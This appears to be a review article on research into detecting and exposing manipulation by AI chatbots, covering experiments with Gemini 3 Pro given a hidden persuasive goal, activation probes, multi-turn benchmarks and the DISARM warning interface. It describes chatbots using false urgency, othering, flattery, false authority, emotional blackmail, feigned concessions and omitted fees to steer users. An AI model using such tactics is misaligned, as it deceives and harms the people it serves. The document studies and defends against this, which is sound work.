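| Doubt in the environment | Undermines trust in information from other people, the media or institutions |
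| Doubt in the user's perception | Questions the person's memory, abilities or view of events |
| Othering and maligning | Sets up an out-group and attributes bad qualities or unfair blame to it |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses the person to follow a group's norms |

Word lists would be poor at detecting most of these. A reply that says "the deadline is tomorrow" creates false urgency only if that is untrue, and whether a reply exaggerates a danger depends on the actual danger. The researchers therefore gave a language model definitions and examples and had it judge each reply.

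They tested this judge on two sets of replies. The first set contained clear cases labelled by two to five university experts. On these, the judge was 94.8% accurate, with a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 93.8%. The second set contained replies in which an earlier version of the judge had found a cue, so it had many borderline cases and no obviously clean replies. On these, accuracy was 57.3% and precision 69.9%. The judge's accuracy in ordinary use is probably between its accuracy on the two sets.

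When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement (alpha) was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do. They may be right, but an alpha of 0.15 is barely better than chance.

### Three times the cues, much the same effect

In the main experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Two groups discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For one group, the researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative cues. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

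The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. The outcomes in the table are percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Public policy | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened an existing view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
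| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did. But the chatbot that used cues more than three times as often did not have a significantly larger effect on any of the four outcomes. Most of the chatbots' advantage over the cards must therefore come from something other than the cues, perhaps answering people's questions and objections.

The instruction to manipulate did matter for the other topics. Among people who initially preferred the other supplement, 55% switched after talking to the chatbot with that instruction, compared with 41% for the chatbot without it. The manipulative chatbot also strengthened the investment choices of more people, 49% compared with 42%. These differences were significant, but without cue counts they can't be attributed to the eight cues. The other chatbot was told not to deceive, which may have made it less persuasive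 in other ways.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual cues in the policy conversations. People were more likely to change their beliefs if their chatbot maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources, and less likely to if it appealed to fear or guilt. The researchers did not adjust these correlations for the number of tests. The correlations also don't show that appeals to fear or guilt backfire, because a chatbot may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. Here is an invented example with 100 sceptics and 100 open-minded people, in which an appeal to fear raises the chance of persuasion by five points in both groups.

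| Persuaded | Sceptics | Open-minded people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an appeal to fear | 9 of 60 (15%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |
| Without one | 4 of 40 (10%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 52 of 120 (43%) |

Because the chatbot uses fear mostly on sceptics, fear seems to make persuasion less likely, although it helps in each group.

A detector that counts cues therefore measures attempts at manipulation, not their success. Measuring attempts is reasonable if, as Akbulut and colleagues hold, bypassing someone's reasoning wrongs them even when it fails. But if a developer instead fitted the weights to changes in belief, guilt and fear could easily receive negative weights. The detector would then rate a conversation as safer the more appeals to guilt it contained, and its table of contributions would show this accurately. The weights might not carry over to other countries, since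 outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Reading persuasion from a model's activations

Another approach uses a linear probe instead of a list of cues. The probe is a logistic regression whose inputs are a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. Training changes only the probe's weights and constant, not the language model, so a probe needs little data.

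Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2, a small open model, using about 100 conversations per class, all written by GPT-4o. One probe predicts whether the persuader succeeds, another identifies the type of appeal (logic, emotion or credibility), and five more estimate personality traits of the person being persuaded. The researchers applied the probes after every turn of generated dialogues and of real conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. They supplemented the real conversations with generated examples of failed persuasion.

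On the generated dialogues, the success probe reached a perfect AUC at the second-last turn. On the charity conversations, it did best around the middle, where people usually say whether they will donate, and did worse when given the rest of the conversation too. Asking Llama whether the person had been persuaded worked best at nearly the same turns.

For types of appeal, the probe's results were closer to those of the reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, than Llama's direct answers were. But similarity to an OpenAI model is a doubtful measure of accuracy here, because agreement between GPT-4 and a human annotator on the same task had a kappa of only 0.33. For personality, no method was consistently best.

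Probes are much faster than prompting if the activations already exist. A company that runs its own chatbot has them and could check every reply with almost no extra computation. Someone with only a transcript must first run a language model on it to get the activations, but can then apply any number of probes. Prompting requires a new request for every question at every turn.

### Polite refusals

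In one charity conversation, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the person refused and said they chose their own charities. It rose again in the last two turns, when the speakers exchanged friendly goodbyes such as "Have a nice day!" Jaipersaud and colleagues conclude that the probe confused positive sentiment with persuasion.

A probe could learn this mistake if people who agree in the training conversations are usually also friendly. For simplicity, suppose the activations contain one number for agreement and one for warmth, and the probe gives each a weight of 2 and adds a constant of −2.

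| Person's response | Agreement | Warmth | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Refuses coldly | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Refuses, then says a warm goodbye | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The probe classifies the first two cases correctly, so a dataset without polite refusals would not expose the problem. The weight on warmth makes the mistake easy to spot in this example, but no single activation in a real network is labeled "warmth", so nothing in the weights would look suspicious. Researchers could detect the mistake by adding the same farewell to many conversations and checking whether the probability rises.

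A probe's score is an exact sum of contributions, but these belong to thousands of unnamed numbers, so the probe is not interpretable in the way a feature-based classifier is. The name "persuasion" describes the label in the training data and doesn't guarantee that the probe responds to persuasion. Like the word-list index, the probe predicts persuasion, not manipulation.

A probe's most useful explanation is the turn at which its probability changes, since a moderator can read that turn. The outputs of several probes could also serve as named scores in a concept bottleneck. Jaipersaud and colleagues tried a simple version, which predicts failure when the person's agreeableness score is below 0.2 or their neuroticism score is above 0.8. In turns 3 to 5, this rule caught many of the failures with few false alarms. The rule is easy to follow, but the scores it uses can be wrong. In one conversation,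 the agreeableness score dropped when the person merely asked for clarification.

### Manipulation over several turns

A detector that counts cues one reply at a time could easily miss manipulation that lies in the order of a chatbot's replies and in what the chatbot leaves out. For example, a chatbot might ask whether a user's friends know much about investing, praise the user two replies later for thinking independently, and eventually recommend a fund without mentioning the fees. None of these replies contains a threat, a guilt trip or a false deadline.

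*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) compares detectors of AI replies that exploit a user's vulnerabilities. Logistic regression on weighted word counts, an interpretable model, has an average AUC of 69.6%, while RoBERTa, a black box, has 86.2%. Adding the user's message as context raises RoBERTa's score to 88.7%. Word counts are a crude kind of interpretable feature, however, and features based on named tactics might do better.

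MentalManip is a collection of about 4,000 two-person conversations, each labeled as a whole for manipulation. In *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025) first asked several Llama models to classify the conversations without training examples. Most labeled nearly every conversation manipulative. Llama 2, for instance, had a recall of 99.7% and an accuracy of 69.6%, which is about the accuracy of labeling every conversation manipulative.

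The researchers then had a reasoning model look for manipulative lines in each conversation ten times, and a second model combined its answers. They trained small Llama models first to find these lines and then to classify whole conversations. The best small model was 82.6% accurate on conversations with unanimous labels, compared with 76.8% for a larger model with ordinary fine-tuning. The published F1 scores, 0.881 and 0.768, exaggerate the improvement because the second repeats the larger model's accuracy. That model's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.83. The best small model still flags about a third of the harmless conversations, judging by its published scores.

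Abdidizaji and colleagues say that pointing out manipulative lines is a way to explain verdicts. But the classifier takes the original conversation as input, not the selected lines, so its verdict may depend on other parts. Identifying the manipulator's technique is even harder, with a best accuracy of 35.7% across 11 techniques such as feigning innocence and playing the victim.

### Frequent tactics and harmful ones

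In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how manipulation develops over a conversation. They tested 13 language models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product or planning a career. GPT-4o played the user in each four-turn dialogue and also scored the dialogues for 15 manipulation strategies, from 0 to 10. Resistance scores, from 0 to 1, measured how well the simulated user kept an independent judgement.

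Vague answers, flattering agreement and attempts to reframe the user's view of a situation were most common early in the dialogues. Invented facts, false claims of authority and feints came mainly in the middle. Emotional blackmail and fostering dependence came mainly towards the end, so a detector that checks only the first reply would miss most of the emotional pressure. Flat denial of facts, the most obvious form of gaslighting, never appeared in the 13,000 dialogues.

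The most frequent strategies were not the most harmful. Flattering feedback scored above 3 on average and false authority below 1, but each additional point for false authority was associated with a drop of 0.126 in the user's resistance, compared with 0.033 for flattering feedback. A detector that gives both the same weight will rate a conversation full of flattery as worse than one with a single convincing lie about the chatbot's expertise.

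Overall, more manipulation went with less resistance (correlation −0.89). This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, because the correlation compares averages for each model and type of scenario, not individual people. A judge that rates a dialogue as manipulative may also be more likely to rate the user as having given in, and a simulated user may not respond as a person would. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) argues more broadly that most benchmarks in this field have no connection to what happens to real people.

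The judge had another advantage over ordinary detectors, because Yue and colleagues gave it the models' private reasoning as well as their replies. Some of the strategies involve hidden intentions, such as pretending to concede a point to lower the user's guard. A feigned concession may look exactly like a sincere one if the judge sees only the replies.

### Showing users the tactics

DISARM, a chatbot interface by Smith and colleagues, identifies manipulative tactics during the conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply indicates emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the tag highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may affect the reader and what hidden motive it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label covers the whole conversation.

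The researchers first tried a panel beside the chat with full details of every tactic. They interviewed 12 people who tested it, and most had ignored the panel because it was too much to read. The short tags were more useful. One participant had felt that the chatbot was pushing but had not known how until reading the tags.

In the main experiment, the 250 people without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the harmful belief the chatbot was promoting, such as support for risky financial decisions. The 238 people with DISARM moved 3.3 points. The difference of 12 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16. People with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased and trusted the chatbot's intentions less, but they challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They argued with what it had said in 28.4%.

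The result shows what accurate explanations might achieve, because DISARM did not have to detect anything. Before each reply, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one hidden motive, and the interface took its labels from that plan. The reply may not have followed the plan, but the plan is much better evidence of intent than a detector would normally have. Smith and colleagues had also tried a language model that identified the tactics from the text. They abandoned it because its kappa with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11 on 100 replies. The annotators' agreement with each other was only moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49.

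A real detector would sometimes warn people about honest chatbots too. If it wrongly tagged 5% of honest replies, each independently, the chance of at least one false tag in ten replies would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The experiment can't show how people would respond to false tags, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so distrust was always the right response. Testing DISARM on an honest chatbot, with occasional false tags, would show whether people also reject good advice.
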